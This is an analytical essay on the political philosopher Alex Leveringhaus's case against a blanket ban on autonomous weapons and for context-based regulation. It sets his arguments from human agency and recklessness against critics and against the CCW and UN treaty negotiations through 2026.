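# Alex Leveringhaus on banning or regulating autonomous weapons

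## Background: Leveringhaus, autonomous weapons and the treaty talks

Alex Leveringhaus is a political philosopher who has written since 2013 about autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that, once programmed and activated, can find and attack targets without further human intervention. He rejects a blanket ban on them and favours regulation that depends on the context of use. He also considers weapons that no operator can override undesirable, and *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022) calls deploying them "with few exceptions, morally reckless".

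Those two views are compatible, because whether a weapon should be illegal and whether a commander should use it are different questions. Leveringhaus mostly answers them in separate works, and he has written no single policy manifesto that combines his answers. In the 2022 chapter, he explicitly leaves the legal status of autonomous weapons for another occasion, so the chapter is not evidence that he opposes a ban. Evidence of his position on a ban has to come from his policy writing, mainly from 2013 and 2014.

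### Career and writings

Leveringhaus worked on autonomous weapons technology at Oxford from 2012 to 2015, as a postdoctoral fellow at the Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict and a fellow of the Oxford Martin School. For a time he held a joint appointment at the institute and a centre for ethics and technology at Delft, in the Netherlands. By 2017 he had moved to the University of Manchester, where he ran a project funded by the Leverhulme Trust on how non-state actors and new combat technologies such as drones and robots affect military intervention.

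Six texts matter for his view of bans and regulation. The earliest is an essay from 2013, followed by a 2014 policy paper he wrote with the international lawyer Gilles Giacca. In his short book *Ethics and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), he assesses the critics' claim that taking humans out of the decision dehumanises war and the advocates' claim that machine autonomy could help to prevent war crimes. According to the publisher's summary, the book also makes a new ethical argument against fully autonomous weapons.

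A year later, Leveringhaus briefly makes what looks like the same argument in a post on distance in warfare, part of the *Autonomous weapons mini-series* on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross. He separates four kinds of distance. A drone pilot is geographically far from the target, and a bureaucrat may be psychologically far from the deaths he helps to arrange. Temporal distance is the time between an act and the killing, as when a landmine kills somebody twenty years after it was buried. Causal distance is the number of steps between a person's act and the killing. The programmer of an autonomous weapon is an extreme case, since the machine carries out every later step of targeting by itself. Causal and temporal distance trouble Leveringhaus most, because they make it hard for anyone to change their mind about a killing. He calls this a strong moral argument against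 developing and deploying weapons with automated "kill chains", the sequence from reconnaissance through the decision to attack to damage assessment.

The remaining two works on the list are book chapters, one from 2021 and the 2022 chapter, which appeared in a Cambridge handbook on responsible AI. By 2022, the point about changing one's mind was called the argument from human agency. In the 2022 chapter, Leveringhaus examines it alongside two objections by other critics and concludes that none of the three shows autonomous weapons to be morally repugnant. He considers their unpredictability a more serious problem.

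### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Definitions in this debate vary a good deal. Leveringhaus gives his fullest definition in the 2022 chapter, where he builds it in four steps.

Leveringhaus begins by defining a weapon as something designed to harm another party. You could stab someone with a butter knife, he remarks, but it is not a weapon in his sense because nobody designed it for stabbing. By the same definition, an unarmed supply robot would not be a weapon, however sophisticated its software.

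The next feature is the absence of real-time human involvement. A person programs the weapon with its mission and deploys it, after which it can deliver its payload with no one guiding or supervising it. Politicians who speak of machines that kill "without human involvement" therefore overstate what Leveringhaus has in mind, since people are involved up to the point of deployment.

In the third step, Leveringhaus separates autonomous weapons from automated ones, though he concedes that the boundary is fluid. His rule of thumb is that an autonomous system responds more flexibly to its surroundings. It might learn from earlier experience, and it has more leeway in how it carries out its instructions. This makes it less predictable, although its programming still confines it to a category of target. A machine ordered to destroy enemy tanks may attack only enemy tanks, but its operators would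 find it hard to foresee where or when it will strike, or which tank it will choose. Much of his later argument depends on this combination of a fixed category and an open choice within it.

The last element of his definition is lethality. A weapon may kill because someone programmed it to attack people, or it may kill people as a side effect of attacking something else. Leveringhaus thinks the second case is morally more problematic, although public condemnation tends to focus on the first. This is partly because he doubts that lawful armies will have much use for machines that hunt individuals. He writes that machine vision can reliably tell a person from an object but cannot determine whether that person is a combatant, and he finds it hard to see how a machine could ever make such a qualitative judgement. He therefore expects armed forces to prefer targets that a machine can recognise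 more easily. He imagines a submarine that hunts other submarines, a stealth aircraft that flies into enemy territory to destroy radar stations, and a robot that seeks out tanks. This forecast is the part of his definition most vulnerable to technical progress since 2022.

Specialists describe the human role in terms of a "loop". With an in-the-loop weapon, a human operator makes each decision to attack in real time. The pilot of an armed drone, for example, may sit thousands of miles away but sees the target and decides whether to fire. An on-the-loop weapon attacks by itself while an operator stands by to override it if necessary. For example, a ship's defensive gun may fire automatically at incoming missiles while a sailor supervises. With an out-of-the-loop weapon, the operator has no role after deployment. Leveringhaus's hunter submarine, operating under the high seas, would belong in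 this category.

In 2022 Leveringhaus uses "autonomous weapon" to mean an out-of-the-loop weapon, one that operates with nobody watching. The definition at the start of this section is broader. It depends on what the machine can do, so it also covers a weapon that could run alone but has an operator supervising it. His charge of recklessness is aimed at unsupervised weapons, not at every weapon that can pick its own target.

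### The rules any weapon has to meet

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, already applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon. Two of its rules come up constantly in the debate. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objects, not civilians. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage.

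Leveringhaus has few legal concerns about technology in itself. In the 2017 post he argues that no kind of distance is in itself a problem for humanitarian law, provided that the parties respect distinction, proportionality and the other legal requirements. He does see a difficulty with enforcement, because when a long causal chain ends in a war crime, each person in it may have contributed too little for a court to hold anyone responsible.

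Leveringhaus's ethical standard is stricter than the legal one. He thinks people should keep the opportunity to reconsider a killing even when the target is legally legitimate. His 2022 chapter uses just war theory as it has developed since Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), particularly its account of justice in the conduct of war. That account, which is close to the law, allows combatants to intentionally kill enemy combatants but not non-combatants. Walzer allows harm to non-combatants only if it is proportionate and the attacker foresees it without intending it, does not use it as a means to a good end, and has taken due care. Leveringhaus concludes that, by this standard, sending out a machine to kill individuals would be impermissible as long as it cannot tell who is a combatant.

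### The treaty talks

The political argument over a ban began at about the same time as Leveringhaus's writing on the subject. Non-governmental groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013 to press for a preemptive ban, a treaty prohibiting the weapons before they came into wide use. Human Rights Watch (2024), one of the founders, reported that the coalition had more than 250 member organisations in 70 countries.

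States began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN framework treaty with separate protocols on particular kinds of weapon. It has 128 parties and five protocols so far. The parties decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block an agreement.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres sided with the campaigners. In 2019 he called machines that can kill without human involvement morally repugnant and said that international law should prohibit them. Leveringhaus titled his 2022 chapter in response to that statement, and he immediately objects to the inference that the weapons should be prohibited because they are repugnant.

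For years the CCW talks produced little beyond discussion. On 17 November 2023 the parties gave their expert group on autonomous weapons the more definite task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Human Rights Watch pointed out that this was not a mandate to negotiate a new protocol. From 2024 the group's Dutch chair drafted and revised a "rolling text" of these elements. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) recorded that this group of countries had grown.

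The UN General Assembly provided a second forum, where no state has a veto. Its disarmament committee, the First Committee, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons on 1 November 2023. According to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), members were warned during the debate that an algorithm must not fully control decisions to kill or harm people. A second resolution, which created a new UN forum for discussion, passed on 2 December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions (Human Rights Watch, 2024). The next, the General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), passed on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. In it, the Assembly wanted the CCW parties to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations". An Assembly resolution does not create a treaty, however large the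 majority, and some of the few states that vote no can block one in the CCW.

The expert group held its last session under the 2023 mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's statement to the *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the draft before the group as a structure of prohibitions and regulations. Diplomats call this a two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest instead of banning them all. As the draft stood on 1 September, it provided for a responsible chain of command and for limits on a weapon's targets, area and duration of operation. It also required that only a human could change the mission and that people could deactivate the weapon. The session ran into Saturday 5 September, when 128 countries agreed on a text, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*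 (2026). Campaigners were unimpressed, and Magnus Løvold of Lex International, which advocates a treaty, called the result heavily watered down.

In New York, 163 countries voted for the 2026 resolution on 29 October, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). The date suggests a vote in the First Committee, since the full General Assembly adopted the 2024 and 2025 resolutions at the start of December.

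The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what should follow the expert group's mandate. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, offered a slower timetable of 15 negotiating days in each of 2027 and 2028. A clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028.

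Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the proposal's wording was weakened. By Thursday evening, square brackets, which mark disputed text, surrounded all the operative parts. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and overnight that became "an instrument". At about two in the morning on Saturday, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

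The conference therefore ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to elaborate an instrument by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules. Løvold writes as an advocate, but Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports the same outcome and similar complaints from activists that Russia and the United States blocked stronger language. Officials were more positive: the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, spoke of a "significant achievement", though she allowed that the glass might be half empty. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) quotes the conference chair, Julien Thöni, as saying only that the 128 states would start drafting over the next two years. A later CCW meeting will decide whether the draft becomes a binding protocol, and each party will again have a veto.

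## Why Leveringhaus rejects a blanket ban and prefers regulation

Leveringhaus set out his objections to a ban before the CCW had held any meetings on autonomous weapons. In June 2013, two months after the launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, he replied in *Much Ado About Killer Robots* to Human Rights Watch, which wanted to ban the weapons, and to Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, who wanted a moratorium on their development. His longer 2014 policy paper with Giacca contains most of what he says about regulation.

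### The 2013 objections

Leveringhaus first objects that nobody had defined what a ban would cover. Some of the weapons did not exist yet, as Human Rights Watch admitted, and some that did exist seemed to fit the description. A landmine blows up whoever steps on it with no operator involved, so one could call it an autonomous weapon. Killer robots perhaps differ from existing weapons in that they sense their surroundings, analyse the information, decide what to do and then do it, though missile defence systems already sense and act by themselves, and traditionally leave only the analysis and the decision to people.

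The Peace Research Institute Oslo saw the same difficulty. Its brief on issues facing the campaign, *Defining the Scope of Autonomy* (2014), called debate over the scope of a prohibition inevitable. Cantrell's master's thesis, *Arguments for Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019), shows that governments later offered definitions that hardly overlap. The Dutch definition covers weapons that select and attack targets matching preset criteria and that nobody can stop after launch, which in Cantrell's view could include a cruise missile. The French definition requires a total absence of human supervision, with no link to the chain of command, and so covers almost nothing. The American definition includes weapons that a human supervisor can override.

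Leveringhaus's other main objection is that critics picture autonomous weapons as replacement soldiers that armies will send to fight people everywhere. He agrees that machines struggle to tell combatants from non-combatants, but says many of the systems under development were meant for targets with a fairly unambiguous "signature". His example was Taranis, a British stealth aircraft that he described as tracking the signals of radar stations and destroying the stations without an operator's help. Whether a weapon is lawful would then depend on the task and the context, so he concludes that a blanket ban is "at first sight" unjustified.

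Taranis was a poor example. A year later, Leveringhaus and Giacca described it as an unarmed test aircraft that could not select its own targets and always flew under an operator's control. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition that homes in on radar emissions by itself, would have been a better one.

He also rejects the claim that robots will make war riskless and therefore more frequent. He notes that the United States had plenty of drones in 2013 but still avoided intervening in Syria, because it did not want a confrontation with Russia and China or prolonged nation-building. He does not think it perverse for machines to "decide" about life and death, since people choose the targets and the machine is not a moral agent that anyone could sensibly praise or blame. He still worries that enemies might hack the weapons, that the algorithms of different robots might interact in unforeseen ways,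 and that the weapons might prove inherently uncontrollable.

### The legal argument of 2014

In *Robo-Wars*, Leveringhaus and Giacca use "robotic weapons" to include remotely piloted drones as well as autonomous weapons. They consider "a blanket endorsement or condemnation" of the whole category impractical. They are much stricter about autonomous weapons specifically, though their conclusion about the whole category is easy to misread as applying to those alone.

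Leveringhaus and Giacca explain that international humanitarian law separates a weapon's nature from its use. An AK-47 is a lawful weapon even though somebody could fire it at civilians. A weapon is unlawful by nature if it causes unnecessary suffering, as poison and blinding lasers do, or if nobody can aim it at a specific military target. Autonomy does not clearly add to the suffering a weapon causes. They also deny that autonomous weapons are indiscriminate by nature, because a machine that cannot recognise civilians might still operate lawfully where there are none, such as on the high seas, in deserts or in outer space. They add that combat between machines might be lawful too.

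Elsewhere the prospects are poor. Leveringhaus and Giacca ask how a robot would tell a child with a toy gun from a soldier with a machine gun, or a sniper lying on the ground from a wounded fighter whom the law protects. A radar station with a distinctive signal is far easier to identify. Proportionality is harder still, because it requires value judgements that nobody knows how to quantify. If a programmer scored civilian life at 1.5 units and an enemy tank at two, the tank might still lose its military value because of gains on another front. A commander could make the judgement beforehand and program the robot to match, which would then work much like a sophisticated precision-guided weapon. But circumstances may change after launch, and Leveringhaus and Giacca think that keeping the judgement up to date would require direct human supervision.

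Conflicts like the one in Afghanistan raise a further problem, because soldiers there had to police a population as well as fight an enemy. Human rights law governs policing and permits lethal force only as a last resort to protect life. Leveringhaus and Giacca, following suggestions by the law professor Matthew Waxman, consider programming robots to follow the stricter human rights rules at all times, or deploying them only where one body of law plainly applies. They lean towards confining autonomous weapons to clear cases of armed conflict. They conclude that the scope for lawful deployment is "at present, highly limited", and that civil wars and humanitarian emergencies are unlikely to offer much.

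Leveringhaus and Giacca's ethical verdict is stricter. They write that autonomous weapons "should not be used directly against humans" and should mostly operate where they are unlikely to encounter any. However, they do not propose this as a legal prohibition or include it in their formal recommendations.

### Existing law, a ban, a moratorium or something else

Leveringhaus and Giacca then assess three policies that others had proposed. One is to rely on existing law, which has the advantage of already being in place. For instance, Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to review the legality of new weapons. But lawyers reviewing a weapon do not have to consider its political effects, which may include terrorism by weaker opponents and an arms race as rival states try to catch up.

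Leveringhaus and Giacca credit supporters of a ban with showing how far the technology falls short and how few lawful uses remain, but they do not think this justifies banning every autonomous weapon. The available definitions could cover existing systems that nobody finds troubling, and some uses of future systems could be legal. States that have invested heavily in research would be unwilling to sign. Leveringhaus and Giacca expect that if these states did sign, they would fill the treaty with gaps and exceptions to protect the systems they already had and those they hoped to build.

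Heyns's moratorium would halt research and development until it was clear whether current law was adequate. Leveringhaus and Giacca think this might appeal to both camps, but they expect the same reluctance from states that have already invested. They also complain that the moratorium's advocates were vague about which issues needed clarifying.

They recommend case-by-case regulation instead. Governments and armed forces would define the contexts in which robotic weapons comply with the law, starting from what the weapons are for. Designers would make it possible to trace every use of force to somebody in the chain of command, perhaps with "black boxes" that record what a robot does and so help to prosecute war crimes. Automation would help human operators make decisions, especially under stress, rather than replace them. They also want operators to be able to override a robot at any stage,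 which would exclude many of the weapons that campaigners fear.

Leveringhaus and Giacca want states and militaries to agree on a "standard of care" that specifies the contexts and purposes for which autonomous weapons are permitted, but they do not explain whether it would be binding or who would settle disputes about it. As far as one can tell, an army could decide for itself whether a thinly populated valley was remote enough to use such weapons there.

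### His statements on treaties

Leveringhaus does not oppose new treaties as such. When the policy paper came out in December 2014, he wrote an article in *The Times*. According to Oxford Faculty of Law's *Robotic weapons*, the article called for a Geneva convention to ensure that wars fought with drones are conducted ethically. *Dr Alex Leveringhaus on why robotic weapons are here to stay*, from Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations, quotes him calling armed drones "just the tip of the unmanned weapons iceberg", since robots might soon carry out more complex tasks by themselves. This suggests that he wanted the convention to cover autonomous weapons too. He also warned, in Oxford Martin School's *Robotic weapons* (2014), that military technology was in danger of outpacing regulation.

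In the 2022 chapter, Leveringhaus denies that repugnance is enough to justify a prohibition. He also distrusts the "Yuck factor", because people may be disgusted by something harmless and unmoved by a real moral problem. It follows, though he does not say so, that his argument is of little use to opponents of a ban, because the absence of repugnance does not settle what the law should be either. States might ban a weapon simply because it is too dangerous.

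Leveringhaus has no recorded verdict on the CCW as a forum. He and Giacca mention the convention only in a note about blinding lasers. In his 2016 book, he notes that the UN discussed a ban in Geneva in 2014 and 2015, but he does not judge the talks. Group Captain Mark Phelps, who reviewed the book for the Royal Air Force's *Air Power Review*, says it concludes that much depends on how one conceptualises the weapons, and mentions no verdict on a ban.

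### Do lawful uses defeat a ban?

Autonomous weapons have some lawful uses, which refutes the claim that current law already forbids all of them. But these uses are a much weaker argument against a new law. Human Rights Watch calls for "a legally binding prohibition" in *The Dangers of Killer Robots and the Need for a Preemptive Ban* (2016), and states are free to prohibit a weapon that they could previously have used lawfully in some places. More than a hundred states have given up cluster munitions altogether, even though a cluster bomb dropped on tanks in an empty desert may hit no civilians.

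Landmines are a particular problem for Leveringhaus's argument. In 2013 he suggested that they were autonomous weapons, and in 2014 he and Giacca listed anti-personnel mines among the weapons that might be indiscriminate by nature. But an army could lay mines in a remote desert with no civilians nearby, and he relies on just such a setting to argue that autonomous weapons are not indiscriminate by nature. He could answer that a mine reacts to anybody who steps on it, whereas an autonomous weapon looks for a particular category of target. But then the weapon would be lawful because of its ability to select targets, and the empty desert would be irrelevant.

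Supporters of a ban still have to explain why limits on use would not be enough. One plausible reason is that weapons spread beyond the setting that justified them. Leveringhaus and Giacca themselves give the example of drones, which militaries first developed for surveillance and then needed only a small step to arm. This makes the case for a prohibition stronger for some autonomous weapons than for others, since a small drone designed to find vehicles in a desert could easily end up in a town, while a submarine built to hunt other submarines will not.

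The campaigners' legal argument is that autonomous weapons cannot distinguish civilians from combatants. Rosert and Sauer point out in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that this argument makes the weapons acceptable once they can. They would give priority to an argument from human dignity, which Leveringhaus does not accept. His own limits have the same weakness, because he and Giacca call the lawful scope for these weapons narrow only "at present", and better machine vision would widen it.

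### Does the definitional objection survive?

Leveringhaus did much to answer this objection himself. In *Autonomous Weaponry*, the second chapter of his book, Leveringhaus (2016) proposes a working definition and places autonomous weapons on a continuum with precision-guided ones. The difficulty is then more that any line between them and older weapons will be somewhat arbitrary than that nobody knows what the weapons are. This is a minor obstacle, since legislators often draw lines on continuums. Leveringhaus and Giacca concede that small differences in degree can have major legal and ethical consequences.

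A narrow exemption could fairly easily address the worry that a ban would cover existing systems. In *Stopping Killer Robots* (2016), the political scientist Frank Sauer suggested that a ban might reasonably exempt automatic defences whose sole purpose is to protect human life by shooting at incoming munitions. Leveringhaus and Giacca feared that such exceptions would create loopholes, but one this narrow would leave the rest of the ban intact. In *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), Sauer favours a different rule, a binding obligation to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. Lawyers would then examine how people use a weapon and have less need to decide whether it belongs to a forbidden category.

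The CCW drafters have combined these methods. Since 2024 their rolling text has described the weapons, roughly, as systems that can identify or select a target and attack it without a human user intervening in those tasks. The 2026 draft added restrictions on targets, area and duration to that description. People can still argue about borderline cases, but the stakes are lower. If the description covers a ship's defensive gun, the navy has to follow some rules for using it but can keep it. The definitional objection therefore still has some force against a blanket ban, but very little against a two-tier treaty. Case-by-case regulation also needs a definition, because otherwise nobody would know which weapons to regulate.

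Leveringhaus and Giacca's prediction that states with large investments in autonomous weapons would resist a ban was better founded. But the November 2026 review conference dropped the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", so the same resistance also hinders binding regulation.

### The Red Cross's limits, and what armies do

The International Committee of the Red Cross set out its own two-tier approach in May 2021. It recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed restricting the types of target, for example to objects that are military by nature, and limiting the duration, area and scale of use. It would also keep these weapons away from civilians and require human supervisors who can intervene and switch them off.

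Most of this is close to what Leveringhaus and Giacca had recommended seven years earlier. The main difference is legal force. In their paper, "should not be used directly against humans" is ethical advice, whereas the Red Cross wants a treaty rule. Article 36, a British advocacy group named after the provision on weapons reviews, also wants a treaty rule. *Targeting people* (2019), published by the group, argues for prohibiting the use of autonomous weapons against people. The Red Cross may also be stricter about unpredictability. In 2022 Leveringhaus called the technology inherently unpredictable but allowed that deploying it in extremely remote places might not be reckless. A prohibition on unpredictable weapons could rule out even that. He has not endorsed the Red Cross's proposal, and any claim that he would is an inference, but his arguments against a blanket ban do not count against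 it.

Leveringhaus more or less expects armed forces to have no interest in using autonomous weapons to target people, in which case a rule against it would matter little. The evidence for this is mixed. He and Giacca describe the SGR-A1, a Samsung robot armed with two machine guns on the border between the Koreas. It could in principle identify and target individual humans without an operator's help, although operators controlled it at the time. Sauer also mentions automatic systems that target humans at borders.

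The war in Ukraine has produced cases closer to Leveringhaus's forecast. Ukraine's security service reported that when some of the drones in its attack on Russian bombers on 1 June 2025 lost their signal, they used artificial intelligence to complete their missions along a planned route. Parked bombers are the sort of target he had in mind. The same month, Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian strike drone, the V2U, that searches for and selects targets by itself. Neither account describes a drone programmed to hunt individuals. But a drone that picks out vehicles along an inhabited front can easily kill bystanders, and Leveringhaus considers such deaths a more serious moral problem than the deliberate targeting of soldiers.

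## Leveringhaus on human control over weapons

Once the Ukrainian drones that attacked Russian bombers in June 2025 lost their signal, their operators could presumably no longer call them off. Campaigners and diplomats usually discuss such cases in terms of meaningful human control, the proposed standard that people must keep real, informed control over the use of force. Leveringhaus does not base his arguments on this phrase in his texts of 2013, 2014, 2017 and 2022, so any account of how much control he would demand has to be reconstructed from those arguments and from what he asks designers and armed forces to do.

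### A standard without agreed content

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British advocacy group that began circulating papers in 2013 arguing that the law should require such control over individual attacks. Governments took more interest in this than in a ban. The idea is easy to grasp and vague enough for states that disagree to use the same words. It also avoids the dispute over definitions.

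They have not agreed on what makes control meaningful. The Dutch government has argued that commanders can exercise it while planning an attack, even if nobody can stop the weapon afterwards. That is plausible for an attack on a bunker at a known location, but much less so for a loitering munition like the newer version of Israel's Harpy, which can search for radars for up to nine hours. In that time, the enemy could move a radar next to a school. At the other extreme, some proposals allow no autonomy, which would rule out missile defences that hardly anyone objects to. A supervisor with a veto is the obvious compromise, but people tend to trust a machine too much when their only job is to overrule choices it has already made.

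In its *Comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), the group Article 36 welcomed wording that would count a weapon as autonomous if it needed only nominal human input after activation. Under that wording, a state could not escape the rules by having a soldier approve every attack without checking it.

The usual phrase in the CCW talks has been "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises the version of 8 November 2024, which prohibited using weapons that operate without such control. The expert group's *Rolling Text* (2025) of 18 December treated this control as a duty and no longer included the prohibition. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asked for an explicit prohibition on systems that inherently lack human control, but expressed no strong preference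 between the two phrases under discussion. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report Vol. 14 No. 1* records that the chair had also moved the phrase from the part of the text on existing humanitarian law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The move suggests a new duty, though not every state reads it that way.

Paragraph 36 of the July 2026 draft contains the requirement, along with the chain of command, the operational limits and the means of deactivation. The limits also cover the scale and number of attacks, and the chain of command must be able to consider ethics as well as law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted to keep all this detail, but in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) it also regretted the removal of an earlier rule that confined the weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks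 and warships. Without that rule, a weapon might strike a civilian bus that soldiers had borrowed and since returned.

On 1 September Human Rights Watch urged the drafters to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Commenting on the final report, Türkiye said, according to a UN transcript, that it understood "control and human judgment" to create no new legal standard and not to require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Campaigners had noticed the trend in the wording, and one side event listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title. The phrase still appears outside the drafts, including in the full title of the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued during the November review conference.

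### The argument from human agency

Leveringhaus's main philosophical reason for keeping people involved first appears in his 2014 paper with Giacca. They observe that some soldiers have killed a great many people, while others could not bring themselves to fire at the enemy, out of mercy, pity, compassion or abhorrence. A robot will shoot if somebody has programmed it to. They tentatively suggest that if anyone has to pull a trigger, it should be a human, who may also decide not to.

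In the 2022 chapter, Leveringhaus starts from the fact that soldiers can refuse orders and have often failed to engage the enemy even when told to. An autonomous weapon has a kind of agency, because it responds to its surroundings and changes them. But once it has picked a human target, it will carry out its programming. If no human is present at the point where the weapon delivers its force, nobody can revise the decision to kill.

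Leveringhaus thinks there can be reason to revise a decision to kill even though an enemy combatant in battle has no right not to be killed, because rights are not the whole of morality. Killing somebody may be permissible and still be worse than sparing him, particularly in war, where people become targets just by being combatants and often die because they were in the wrong place. In his 2017 post for the ICRC blog, he mentions Walzer's "naked soldiers", who are defenceless and pose no threat at that moment. Soldiers have developed informal norms against killing them because they know what it is to be vulnerable themselves. Leveringhaus uses the example to ask whether such norms can survive drone warfare, but it also illustrates the kind of restraint he has in mind.

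The most forceful version is his 2017 "strong moral argument" against automated kill chains, which rests on the gravity of any decision to kill. Leveringhaus does not mean that people should always spare life. He says it would be wrong not to shoot a hostage-taker who is threatening a small child.

In 2022 he concedes much more. He argues that sparing an enemy combatant is desirable but not strictly a duty, so a large enough reduction in casualties could justify replacing soldiers with machines. An objection based on human dignity would not allow this. Leveringhaus still thinks the reduction would have to be large, and he puts the burden of proof on those who defend the weapons, but he does not say how many lives would be enough. The two versions are technically compatible, since other considerations can outweigh a strong argument, but a reader of the 2017 post would not guess that any number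 of lives saved could persuade him to accept the weapons.

### Does this fit what he wrote in 2013?

In 2013 Leveringhaus dismissed every version of the complaint that machines should not decide about life and death. His later argument about agency is consistent with this on the main point, though it can look like another version of the complaint. In *What's so bad about killer robots?*, Leveringhaus (2016) still describes the robots as executing decisions that their programmers have made, so the robots cannot reconsider those decisions. He objects to them anyway because they replace human agency with artificial agency, which he thinks people should resist.

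His view of soldiers changed, though he does not remark on it. In 2013 he argued that soldiers, like robots, do not choose their own targets, because they act under orders. From 2014 he values soldiers' ability to disobey, and in 2022 he writes that human agency "consists in refusing to carry out an order". The 2013 comparison leaves out this ability, on which his later argument depends.

He also came to allow the weapon a small choice of its own. In the 2022 chapter, he distinguishes the programmer's "macro-choice" to attack enemy combatants from the weapon's "micro-choice" of which combatant to attack. He does not object to the micro-choice itself, since a mortar shell kills just as arbitrarily.

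### Criticism of the agency argument

Cantrell, whose 2019 thesis criticises the 2016 article's version of the argument, thinks engineers could program something like mercy. He takes up the roboticist Ronald Arkin's idea of an "ethical governor", software that restrains a weapon's use of force. A robot might default to non-lethal measures and capture any enemy soldier who posed no direct threat. Cantrell adds that human soldiers have a poor record of showing mercy on a large scale, partly because propaganda teaches them to see the enemy as less than human.

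Leveringhaus does not discuss programmed mercy in 2022. He could answer that a rule for sparing people is also a decision made in advance, which nobody can revise when a case comes up that the programmer did not foresee. This seems right about human agency, but it does not show that fewer people would be spared. Because he now accepts that saving lives can outweigh the loss of agency, a robot that spared more people might meet his own standard. The question matters little in practice for most existing weapons, such as loitering munitions, because they cannot take prisoners.

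In his other objection, Cantrell reads Leveringhaus as claiming that death by machine is undignified. He replies, quoting the military analyst Paul Scharre, that there is nothing dignified about being blown up by a bomb or drowning in a sinking ship. Leveringhaus fully answers this objection in his 2022 chapter. He says that his argument does not rely on human dignity, and he makes much the same reply as Cantrell to critics who do rely on it.

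The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller has made the more general charge that critics of autonomous weapons idealise human soldiers. Schwarz and Renic, in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), answer that no criticism they know of assumes that people in war are mostly good. Leveringhaus's argument does not, because it requires only that a soldier might hold fire. But the less often soldiers show mercy, the fewer lives a machine would have to save to make up for losing that mercy.

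Leveringhaus considers the objection that his argument comes too late, because modern weapons have already separated soldiers from the people they kill. During the Kosovo war, NATO pilots dropped bombs from 15,000 feet on coordinates they had been given and never saw their targets. He replies that a pilot still has to decide whether to push the button, whereas an out-of-the-loop weapon removes human agency entirely after deployment.

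This reply needs some repair, since no one can revise a decision to fire a gun once the bullet has left it either. The better contrast is what people know at their last chance to stop. A rifleman can see whom he is about to shoot, and even a bomber pilot knows the particular place and time of his attack. Whoever launches an autonomous weapon gives up control before anybody knows whom it will kill or when. Leveringhaus does not draw this contrast in 2022, but it fits his 2017 complaint about causal and temporal distance.

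The agency argument is therefore not decisive against a weapon that works as well as its defenders hope. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, go further and argue against autonomous weapons even if they outperform humans in following the rules of combat. Leveringhaus puts more weight on the weapons' actual defects.

### Recklessness and regaining control

Just war theorists have written a great deal about harm that an attacker intends or foresees. Leveringhaus thinks they have neglected accidents, which kill many non-combatants even though no one intends or foresees the harm. People can still be to blame for an accident if they knew the risk and went ahead. He gives the example of armies that trust precision weapons so much that they use them over crowded cities.

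Autonomous weapons make this worse because the technology is unpredictable, and the commander knows that such a weapon may do something nobody foresaw. Leveringhaus imagines an autonomous tank running over a civilian on the way to its target, and a submarine mistaking a boat full of refugees for an enemy vessel. A robot that learns from experience might classify all children as threats after one child throws a rock at it. He considers it reckless to take such risks in most of the places where states have fought in the past twenty-five years.

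Defenders of the weapons answer that humans are unpredictable too. Leveringhaus replies that machines cannot replace soldiers like for like, so human error will remain, and that machines are at present unlikely to do any better. He adds that an armed system can do far more damage than any single soldier, and that this alone makes deployment reckless with few exceptions. This last reply is weak, because a bomber pilot can also do more damage than a single soldier. The fair comparison is between the same weapon with and without a person in control. He puts the point better in his conclusion, where he says it is reckless to deploy an unpredictable weapon without continuing human oversight and a way to establish operator control rapidly. This version allows that supervision can keep deployment from being reckless.

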